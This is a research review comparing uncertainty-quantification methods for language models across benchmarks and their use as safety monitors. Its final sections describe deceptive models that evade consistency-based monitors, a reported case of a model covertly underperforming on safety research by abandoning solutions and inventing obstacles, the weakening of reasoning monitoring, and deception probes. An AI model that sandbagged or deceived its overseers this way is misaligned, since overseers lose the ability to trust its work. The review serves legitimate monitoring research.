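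One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The two correct and four wrong candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Raw probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

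Across all the questions, the probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once, so no metric that compares sampled answers could have found it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy only modestly, to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for a majority vote and 21.2% for greedy decoding.

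The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of access from that of training, because the probe was trained on labelled questions and the external scores were not. A trained calibrator that reads only text might have closed part of the gap. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) isolates the value of a model's own hidden states by comparing them with those of another model that reads the same material. A probe on the model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions where the models disagreed, but had no advantage in mathematics. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that an open model's signals can stand in for those of the model that answered.

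### A later test of where the knowledge is lost

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced how far such knowledge gets toward the output. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, answered "YES" every time, so its answers held no information about validity. An internal probe tested on unfamiliar logical structures still had an AUROC of 0.964.

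Most of that signal was also in the final logits. The logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always chose "YES". Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median difference worked about as well and needs no labels, though it relies on about half of the conclusions being valid. A monitor that only ranks answers would not need the correction.

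The probe's advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where the AUROC was 0.989 with the probe and 0.980 with the logits. A user of a closed model could compute the same logit difference from log probabilities if the API returned them for both tokens.

The probe still had an advantage on questions about where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.59 for the logits. In ordinary text generation, however, ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on unfamiliar data. The largest model that Villuri and colleagues tested has only 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the strongest current models.

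Questions that a model cannot answer are harder to flag without access to its hidden states. *DECK* (2026) examines SelfAware, a dataset with many such questions, and finds that models often repeat the same confident fabrication. Token probabilities, a judge model and agreement between answers then all fail, and no weighted combination of the three raised the AUROC above 0.61. The middle layers of the one open model studied still carried some signal.

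### Access and training are separate requirements

RAUQ requires no training, but it needs access to the model's internals. The calibrator by Hayes and colleagues works from text alone, but training it takes thousands of graded answers. The table sorts the main methods by the access they need.

| Method | Access to the model | Training or labels | Answers generated per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | None | 1 |
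| External calibrator | Text | Graded answers | 1 |
| Discrete semantic entropy, degree measure | Text | None | About 10 |
| Log probability | Token probabilities | None | 1 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, or graded examples in the prompt | 1, plus a short check |
| Predictive entropy | Token probabilities | None | About 10 |
| Semantic density | Token probabilities | None | 1, plus 4 to 10 references |
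| Logit Magnitude | Raw logits | None | 1 or less |
| RAUQ | Attention and token probabilities | None, apart from one tuned setting | 1 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | None | Several |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Training on sampled answers, no grading | 1 |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | Graded answers | 1 |

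## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

Studies that introduce a metric usually choose their own models, questions and marking method, so their scores are hard to compare. Several larger studies have run many metrics under the same conditions. Most of these mainly compare text-only metrics with metrics that use token probabilities, which they call white-box and this report calls grey-box. Few include metrics that use hidden states or attention weights.

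### Early comparisons

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested text-only metrics on five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 70B. Their questions covered common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, ethics and professional knowledge. They varied how they asked for confidence, how they obtained several answers and how they combined the results.

In one variant, the model states its confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the software multiplies these numbers, so five steps at 0.95 each give an overall confidence of 0.77. Another variant adds a misleading hint to the question and checks whether the model changes its answer. A third weights each sampled answer by its stated confidence. If a model answers "Canberra" twice, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and "Sydney" once with 0.7, the confidence in "Canberra" is 1.7/2.4 = 0.71, compared with 0.67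 from a plain vote.

No text-only variant was consistently best, and all of them struggled with questions that required professional knowledge. White-box metrics did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522 for the text-only score. The text-only score was barely better than guessing, so it had almost no practical value in that comparison, though Xiong and colleagues call the gap narrow.

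*Generating with Confidence*, also from 2023, found a gap of similar size, but with much higher scores. In one TriviaQA setting, semantic entropy with token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.875, and the best text-only measure had about 0.82.

### Twenty-four text-only metrics

Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only metrics on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They sampled 500 open-ended questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and 500 closed-ended questions from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers. The table shows averages for selected metrics, including the best and worst in each column.

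| Metric | Open-ended: AUROC | ECE | Closed-ended: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| Verbalized distribution, five answers | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | n/a | n/a |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | n/a | n/a |
| Verbalized distribution, one answer | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 |
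| PathWeight | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.629 | 0.217 |
| COTA | 0.698 | 0.283 | 0.502 | 0.165 |
| T3 | n/a | n/a | 0.858 | 0.134 |
| UF Calibration | n/a | n/a | 0.856 | 0.120 |

The two metrics with the highest AUROC on closed-ended questions, T3 and UF Calibration, work only when the possible answers are known, so they are not task-agnostic. T3 has the model write an explanation for each option and then compare the explanations. UF Calibration multiplies how certain the model is about the question by how firmly it sticks to an option. It measures the second by replacing the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checking whether the model returns to its original choice.

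T3 can also make the answers less accurate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had an AUROC of 0.865, but accuracy was only 66%, compared with 78% for the model's ordinary answers. Tests of a metric that changes the answers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as ranking.

COTA and PathWeight examine the reasoning behind several answers. COTA measures how closely the steps match. Wang and Zhang suggest this is too strict, because two sound arguments for the same conclusion can use different steps. PathWeight merges similar steps into a network and assigns higher confidence to answers that more paths support. It did better than COTA but had the highest calibration error on closed-ended questions.

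No metric was best in every test. On open-ended questions, the highest AUROC came from SteerConf for both Qwen models, from the verbalized distribution over five answers for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from TopK over five answers for GPT-5-mini. The best metric also varied by dataset, with DiNCo ranking answers best on CoQA and SteerConf ranking them best on HotpotQA.

Good ranking sometimes came with very poor calibration. GPT-5-mini answered about 96% of the CoQA questions correctly under SteerConf, but its calibration error was 0.44. Wang and Zhang think the most cautious of SteerConf's prompts lowered the model's confidence far too much.

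Overconfidence was the more common problem on hard questions. Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and when it stated its confidence after reasoning, its calibration error was 0.64. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been about 90%. Asking for a full distribution, with "none of the above" as an option, lowered the error to 0.20, and combining five such answers lowered it to 0.08.

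The calibration figures are harder to compare than the AUROCs. Many metrics based on repeated answers don't naturally range from 0 to 1, so Wang and Zhang set aside 50 labelled questions for tasks such as fitting a conversion to that scale, which an operator without labels could not do.

### What the same budget buys

The next table arranges some of these metrics by how many responses they need per open-ended question. Metrics that compare answers need six, because Wang and Zhang drew five samples and scored a separate answer generated at low temperature.

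| Method | Responses per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated after reasoning | 1 | 0.722 |
| Verbalized distribution | 1 | 0.771 |
| Confidence stated after reasoning, five answers | 5 | 0.808 |
| Verbalized distribution, five answers | 5 | 0.825 |
| SelfCheckGPT, the best of 11 metrics that compare answers | 6 | 0.783 |
| Collab Calibration | At least 10 | 0.787 |

A single verbalized distribution did better than four of the 11 metrics that compare answers, including semantic entropy, with about a sixth of the compute. Someone who can generate five answers should probably still ask for confidence in each one, since this adds few tokens and raised the AUROC by several points. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the five-answer verbalized methods select the answer with the highest average confidence, while the other metrics score the low-temperature answer.

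More computation did not reliably produce better scores. Collab Calibration uses five agents with assigned roles to propose answers and five general agents to discuss them, but it barely beat SelfCheckGPT. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with a minority answer may adopt the majority answer, which reinforces shared mistakes.

ArgLLMs also relies on debate. The model writes arguments for and against an answer and rates the strength of each, and the software combines the ratings. For example, if an answer starts with a confidence of 0.7 and has one supporting argument rated 0.6 and one opposing argument rated 0.5, the difference of 0.1 moves the confidence a tenth of the way to 1, to 0.73. Its AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.721, no better than asking the model once. Because the same model rates the arguments, its overconfidence can affect the result.

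In tests on Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of metrics that compare answers generally rose with the number of samples, but that of verbalized confidence fluctuated without a steady gain.

Ou and colleagues ranked 16 metrics by their average performance on seven measures when models answered without reasoning first. The degree measure and the eigenvalue count, which both need repeated answers, ranked highest. The log probability of a single answer came next, and it requires access to token probabilities but no extra generation.

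P(True) needs one short extra call, but its results were erratic. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.858 for Qwen3-4B but 0.487 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is slightly worse than guessing. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues also found that P(True) was usually no better than random on two open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. They suggest that the models were too small to detect gaps in their own knowledge. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B is smaller than both.

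### How far can these scores be trusted?

Strong models now make so few mistakes on some of these benchmarks that it is hard to measure how well a method predicts them. GPT-5-mini answered 94.4% of the CoQA questions correctly when it gave a verbalized distribution, leaving only 28 wrong answers out of 500. With so few, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The distribution had an AUROC of 0.803 from one answer and 0.727 from five, but this drop could easily be chance.

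Mistakes by the judge also lower a metric's measured AUROC more when the model is usually right. Suppose the judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, and the model gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The judge marks 49 of the wrong answers as wrong, but also 19 of the correct ones, so 28% of the answers it marks as wrong are actually correct. A metric with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of 0.72. If the model were right only half the time, the same judge would lower the measured AUROC only to 0.79.

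An error rate of 2% is realistic for a good judge. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on factual claims with human labels, and the two agreed on 98% of a sample of 97 English claims but only 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones.

Some results depend heavily on the rule used to score the answers. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with a reference in the same order, so it can give a high score to a sentence that differs from the reference only by the word "not". On summaries, Vashurin and colleagues found that one metric, conditional pointwise mutual information, beat all the others by a wide margin under ROUGE-L. Its advantage disappeared when they used AlignScore, in which a language model compares the two texts. They suspect the advantage came from flaws in ROUGE-L.

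The scoring rule can determine whether text-only metrics perform best. On translations, metrics that use an entailment model to compare answers were clearly best under AlignScore, but no type of metric was clearly best under COMET, a measure of translation quality. AlignScore and an entailment model both check whether one text supports another, so they may make some of the same mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* describes a similar problem with length bias, where the metric and the scoring rule are both affected by something other than correctness.

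Prompts also affect the scores. On TriviaQA, the degree measure had an AUROC of 0.72 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Wang and Zhang's test but only 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 when Ou and colleagues asked for an answer without reasoning. The model versions and sampled questions also differ, but this gap is far larger than the differences between most metrics within either study.

Even within one study, different metrics may be computed on different answers. When Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions without a separate reasoning stage, log probability and verbalized confidence had similar AUROCs (0.61 and 0.59). But the average error rate along the risk-coverage curve was 94% for log probability and 69% for verbalized confidence, probably because the prompt that asked for confidence led to many more correct answers.

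The choice of questions has a similarly large effect. In the tests by Hayes and colleagues, semantic entropy worked on TriviaQA but was near chance on hard reasoning questions. A high average on familiar quiz sets is therefore weak evidence of how a metric will perform on difficult work.

### Questions with several right answers

Most of these benchmarks assume that each question has one correct answer. The question about Pac-Man levels has two valid answers, 256 and 21. A model that gives each half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69, while a model that always gives the same invented number has an entropy of zero, so the metric would rate the invented answer as more reliable. Token probabilities have the same weakness, because the first model divides its probability between two answers. Access to token probabilities does not remove the drop in performance that Staliūnaitė and colleagues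 found on ambiguous questions.

Clarifying the question does not always help, since some clear questions have several right answers. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) collects 2,042 of these questions, including one that asks for the judges in the first season of "Britain's Got Talent", and compares results on them with results on similar questions that have one answer.

A model asked to list three judges can start with any of them, so the first token may have a low probability even if the model knows all three. On questions about world knowledge, the AUROC of the highest first-token probability fell from 0.82 for single answers to 0.70 for lists with Llama-3-8B, and from 0.73 to 0.65 with Qwen1.5-7B. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC of first-token entropy was 0.69 for both single answers and lists, but on commonsense questions it fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

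Yang and colleagues also found that agreement among five responses still predicted correctness across models and tasks, while models overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a number. The lists and the single answers come from different questions, so some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than the number of right answers. But the results give no reason to expect token probabilities to work better than repeated answers when there are more right answers.

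### The gap by kind of task

Vashurin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two kinds of access. They tested Mistral-7B and Stable LM 2 12B on four sets of questions, two sets of translations and one set of summaries. The table shows the best prediction rejection ratio in each group for answers of different lengths, with AlignScore as the main measure of quality.

| Answer length in characters | Best white-box or grey-box metric | Best text-only metric |
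|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 (log probability) | 0.64 (degree measure) |
| 3–6 | 0.63 (claim-conditioned probability) | 0.56 (degree measure) |
| 7–24 | 0.73 (SAR) | 0.74 (degree measure) |
| 25–85 | 0.64 (SAR) | 0.71 (degree measure) |
| 86–138 | 0.72 (semantic entropy) | 0.77 (degree measure) |
| 139–210 | 0.68 (semantic entropy) | 0.78 (degree measure) |
| 211–1,000 | 0.52 (SAR) | 0.64 (eccentricity) |

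SAR weights tokens and sampled answers by their relevance to the meaning, and eccentricity is another measure based on the network of answers. Each row shows whichever metric turned out best, which favors the white-box and grey-box group because it contains more metrics. Text-only metrics still lead in every row at seven characters or more.

For very short answers, token probabilities work better than methods that sample several answers, and they take less computation because log probability needs only one answer. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice question leaves little room for answers to vary. A handful of samples also gives only a rough estimate of a probability that could be read directly from the model.

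Users of closed models may recover some of this loss by asking the model how confident it is. Vashurin and colleagues found that verbalized confidence clearly beat sampling for GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice exam questions, although sampling was better on TriviaQA and CoQA. Wang and Zhang found that a single verbalized distribution also beat semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.795 compared with 0.692. Neither study compared a verbalized distribution with the same model's token probabilities, so it is unknown how much of the loss remains.

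Text-only metrics probably do lead on longer answers, but by less than the table shows, because AlignScore favored them so much on translations. The best grey-box metrics in these rows also sample several answers, so they take a lot of computation even though they use token probabilities. The score for log probability alone drops from 0.71 on the shortest answers to 0.26 on the longest, where much of the uncertainty is about wording.

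Hidden states were of little use on their own in this benchmark. Three metrics that measure how far an input's hidden states lie from those of training examples never scored above 0.16 for any answer length. They mainly detect unusual inputs rather than wrong answers. Combining such a distance with token probabilities worked much better on questions. The combined metric, HUQ-MD, was among the best overall on the four question sets, and on GSM8K with Stable LM it beat every other metric by a wide margin. But it needs training examples, and across all tasks its ratio was at most 0.10 for answers longer than 24 characters. The benchmark did not include RAUQ, which uses attention weights and beat the sampling metrics on questions in the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues. Internal access may therefore help more than the table suggests.

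On quiz questions, how well the methods perform depends more on the model than on the type of access. The table shows the AUROCs that Ou and colleagues measured on TriviaQA when the models answered without reasoning.

| Metric | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
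| Degree measure (text only) | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Verbalized confidence (text only) | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 |

Log probability beat the degree measure by 0.09 on Qwen3-4B but lost to it by 0.24 on Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama models may vary their wording more, which would lower the probability of each answer without changing its meaning. Semantic entropy with token probabilities added did not beat the degree measure by more than a rounding error on any of the four models.

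Text-only metrics had a larger advantage when models reasoned before answering. Ou and colleagues report that reasoning raised ranking scores, averaged across models and tasks, by 16% for metrics that compare answers and by 10% for those that use a single answer. On GSM8K mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, BSDetector had an AUROC of 0.927 and the degree measure 0.884, compared with 0.742 for semantic entropy with token probabilities and 0.708 for log probability. A long explanation contains many tokens whose probabilities have little to do with whether the final number is right.

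Methods using either type of access worked poorly on code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, log probability had an AUROC of 0.57 and SelfCheckGPT had 0.63 for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning, each with a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. The degree measure had an AUROC of 0.41 for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning, so programs that agreed more were, if anything, more often wrong. Entailment models learn from ordinary sentences and may not recognize when two programs do the same thing. Running the programs and comparing their outputs would be a better test, but it would not be task-agnostic.

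For individual claims in a long text, the main advantage of token probabilities is that they require fewer requests to the model. Claim-conditioned probability replaces tokens in a claim with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes, so it ignores uncertainty about wording. It works from the original text and its token probabilities, while the text-only method of Farquhar and colleagues asks separate questions about each claim and needs several extra responses per claim. Vashurin and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on 2,499 claims from biographies by Mistral-7B and measured an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for log probability. The test did not include sampling metrics.

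## Can black-box metrics replace white-box ones in safety use?

On ordinary question answering, metrics computed from text alone do about as well as metrics that use token probabilities, except when the answers are very short. In safety use, they can mostly replace white-box metrics for catching honest mistakes, although they miss common misconceptions. Low uncertainty gives no assurance against deliberate deception at any level of access to the model, and white-box deception detectors are promising but unproven. Outside auditors have the strongest case for access to a model's internals, mostly for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty.

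### Why repeated errors look certain

A model that has learned a falsehood will state it consistently, and neither black-box nor white-box metrics compare its answers with the facts. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.02. Ten independent answers then have an 82% chance of all being "Sydney", which would give an estimated semantic entropy of zero. More answers would only bring the estimate closer to 0.10, the entropy of the model's own distribution. Token probabilities lead to the same conclusion with less computation, since the log probability of "Sydney" is −0.02, which also indicates near-certainty.

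A model's answers to the same question often agree even when they are wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question in seven datasets and grouped them by meaning. All the answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, with the lowest share on a set of ambiguous questions and the highest on a set of financial summaries.

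The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4, a closed model, on the six datasets with more than 30 questions. The graded measure also uses only text, but it computes entropy directly from the similarities between answers instead of sorting the answers into groups. The measure in the last column combines the entropy of the token probabilities with how much the model's confidence varies between answers.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded measure | Token probabilities |
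|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless on four of the six. Token probabilities helped most on the finance questions and SQuAD, even though the API returned only one candidate token at each step. But the graded text-only measure did best on the financial summaries. It used the same similarities as semantic entropy, so semantic entropy's grouping must have hidden differences between the answers. An embedding model can easily represent two long summaries as equivalent when they differ in one figure. The result also depends on the model, since the graded measure scored only 0.468 on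 summaries by GPT-4.1-mini.

Token probabilities do not solve the problem of repeated errors. When all the answers fell into one group, wrong answers had a higher median token uncertainty than correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from a score that carries no information.

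### Confident errors about things the model knows

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected quiz and search questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then put the same questions in slightly different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are studying for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

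The seven open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, now got some of these questions wrong. The researchers measured certainty with the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, so a monitor using it would have failed to flag them.

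Training a model to follow instructions made this worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral-7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma-2-27B was no better than Gemma-2-9B.

The two settings share more of these errors than chance would produce. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the high-probability errors in the two settings overlapped by 27% (the shared errors as a share of all those found in either setting), while random sets of wrong answers of the same size overlapped by about 4%.

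Grey-box access helped somewhat. When Simhi and colleagues used uncertainty to decide which answers to withhold, a metric based on the diversity of sampled answers missed the most errors. Token probabilities and predictive entropy missed fewer, but still a substantial share. In the published version of the paper, Simhi and colleagues add a probe-based method and report that it outperforms existing methods on these errors.

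However, the researchers chose questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, so a text-only monitor could extract the question from the conversation, ask it separately and compare the answers. Metrics that reword the prompt already do something similar. But a real conversation may not contain one clear question to extract.

### Errors that survive rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested how many errors rewording can expose. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When an answer was wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases of the question with different instructions and sampling settings. An error is recoverable if any of these attempts gives the correct answer. It is persistent if none does and the model never expresses doubt. The paper calls persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar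 and colleagues use that word for errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

The researchers labelled the errors twice, the second time with an added instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the types of error and how often, on average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed each type. The detectors received only the original question.

| Type of error | Share of errors, doubt not invited | Missed | Share of errors, doubt invited | Missed |
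|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Model expresses doubt | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Once the models could admit ignorance, the detectors missed 50.4% of the remaining persistent errors. This figure is uncertain because the detectors varied widely (the standard deviation was 33.5 percentage points). These persistent errors were only 4% of all errors, so the missed ones were about 2% of all errors. Missed recoverable errors made up about 23%, which makes them the larger problem for a monitor.

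The fall from 36% to 4% suggests that a text-only monitor can expose many persistent errors by asking the question in several ways and inviting the model to say that it doesn't know. This may also cause false alarms, but the table does not show how often a model would express doubt about a correct answer, because Kim and colleagues labelled only questions that the models had answered wrongly.

Among uncertainty-based detectors, those that use internal signals were best at finding persistent errors, and those that use verbal signals were worst. This is some evidence for white-box access, but only four methods use internal signals, and both models are small.

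### Misconceptions and the value of labels

White-box methods have their clearest advantage on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* compared probes with P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, using four open models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while the other methods had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. The advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three other datasets, about the same as a classifier that read hidden states.

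Most of the white-box advantage came from labelled examples rather than from access to the model's internals alone. Simple internal features that used no labels scored only 0.51 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, about the same as the output-based scores. A more complex probe that learns from contrasting statements without labels scored 0.54 to 0.85, depending on the model.

Labels from one dataset were not enough for other tasks. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several datasets, with the test dataset left out, raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. This is more encouraging than the results of Vazhentsev and colleagues, whose trained detectors mostly failed on datasets left out of training. But the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* were applied to prepared correct and incorrect answers, while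 a monitor has to work on text that the model wrote.

Comparing a model's answers with those of other models helped little on TruthfulQA. When Hamidieh and colleagues withheld a fifth of the answers, accuracy on the rest was 75.0% using only the target model's own consistency and 73.0% when they also used disagreement with other models. Possible reasons are that models share misconceptions and that some questions have several acceptable answers.

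### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can fail even if each of its steps looks safe. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, each with a 95% chance. The task has about a 60% chance of success if errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if no two ever do. Accurate confidence scores for single steps therefore don't determine the task's chance of success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proves this in general and finds that errors in real runs are not independent.

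The paper also measured four models' calibration at several points during runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs, so a monitor that looks well calibrated overall may be least reliable near the end of a long task.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether uncertainty can predict an agent's failure in advance. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters searched the web to answer hard questions from three benchmarks, using up to 80 tool calls. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers also recorded token probabilities.

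Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The table compares it with other scores for two of the models, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Score at the end of the run | Access | Runs needed | Qwen3.5-122B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| Degree measure | Text | 8 | 0.812 | 0.822 |
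| Discrete semantic entropy | Text | 8 | 0.807 | 0.830 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | Token probabilities | 8 | 0.715 | 0.621 |
| Highest token entropy | Token probabilities | 1 | 0.700 | 0.721 |

All three text-only scores beat both scores that use token probabilities. Users of a closed model could compute the text-only scores, but the eight complete runs required would be expensive and could repeat any harmful action eight times. The study did not include scores computed from hidden states.

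The same scores were poor early warnings. Halfway through a run, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on five scores together did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues explain this by how often agents change direction. On one web-browsing benchmark, the agent abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and it changed direction an average of 8.5 times per run. Its confidence in an abandoned search has little bearing on the final answer. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The researchers recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low.

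That advice suits web research, where a failed run wastes only time and money, but not an agent that can take irreversible actions. The study's weak early results do not establish how well uncertainty scores would work for such an agent, because its monitor has to detect a wrong next action rather than predict a wrong final answer.

Other evidence suggests watching what an agent does as well as how certain it is. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that sequence probability and stated confidence fail to predict failure on long tasks, while the steps where agents failed were highly repetitive. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool. Its own score for each step is

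risk = max(U, αA, βB, γC)

where U is the surprise of the agent's tokens, A measures repetition, B measures the mismatch between an action and what the agent observed, and C measures poor coordination with the user. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of the last three. If U is 0.2, A is 0.9 and the others are zero, the risk is 0.9 with all weights at 1, whereas an average of the four would be only 0.28. Only U needs token probabilities. The others describe behavior that an outside monitor can read from a complete record of the run.

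### A model that means to mislead

A model that intends to deceive can be certain about what it writes. If it has failed a test and consistently plans to report success, it will do so in all ten of ten samples. The token probabilities will be high and the semantic entropy will be zero. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't help, because a model that lies about the test can also lie about how sure it is.

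A deceptive model's answers might still disagree by accident. A model that invents details to support a lie may invent different ones each time, and one that deliberately answers at random will contradict itself. But a more careful model could avoid this, for example by repeating one plausible wrong answer. High disagreement can therefore be a reason to investigate, but consistent answers are not evidence that a model is honest.

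Such behavior can be hard to notice. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

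OpenAI did not test uncertainty metrics, so the case is not direct evidence that they would have failed. It does show that a single failure is weak evidence of underperformance. The model failed about 90% of items under one framing and 84% under the other, so one failure raises the odds of underperformance by only about 7%. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take roughly 500 independent graded items under each framing. Comparing failure rates needs only black-box access, but it shows a pattern across many tasks and cannot identify which runs were dishonest.

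Monitoring a model's visible reasoning, another text-based safeguard, is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. It adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

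### Deception probes

White-box researchers look for deception itself instead of uncertainty. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

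The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. This is far better than any uncertainty metric has done on hard factual questions, and the probe worked on tests quite different from the simple examples it was trained on. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. The researchers consider the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

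In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes' accuracy depended on the model. It was no better than chance on the smallest models, 70% to 80% on models above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on versions trained for reasoning.

They also repeatedly removed the direction that a probe had found in the hidden states and looked for another. This revealed about 20 directions associated with deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so deception doesn't correspond to a single direction. Because the deceptive arguments defended incorrect answers, some of these directions may reflect falsehood rather than intent to deceive.

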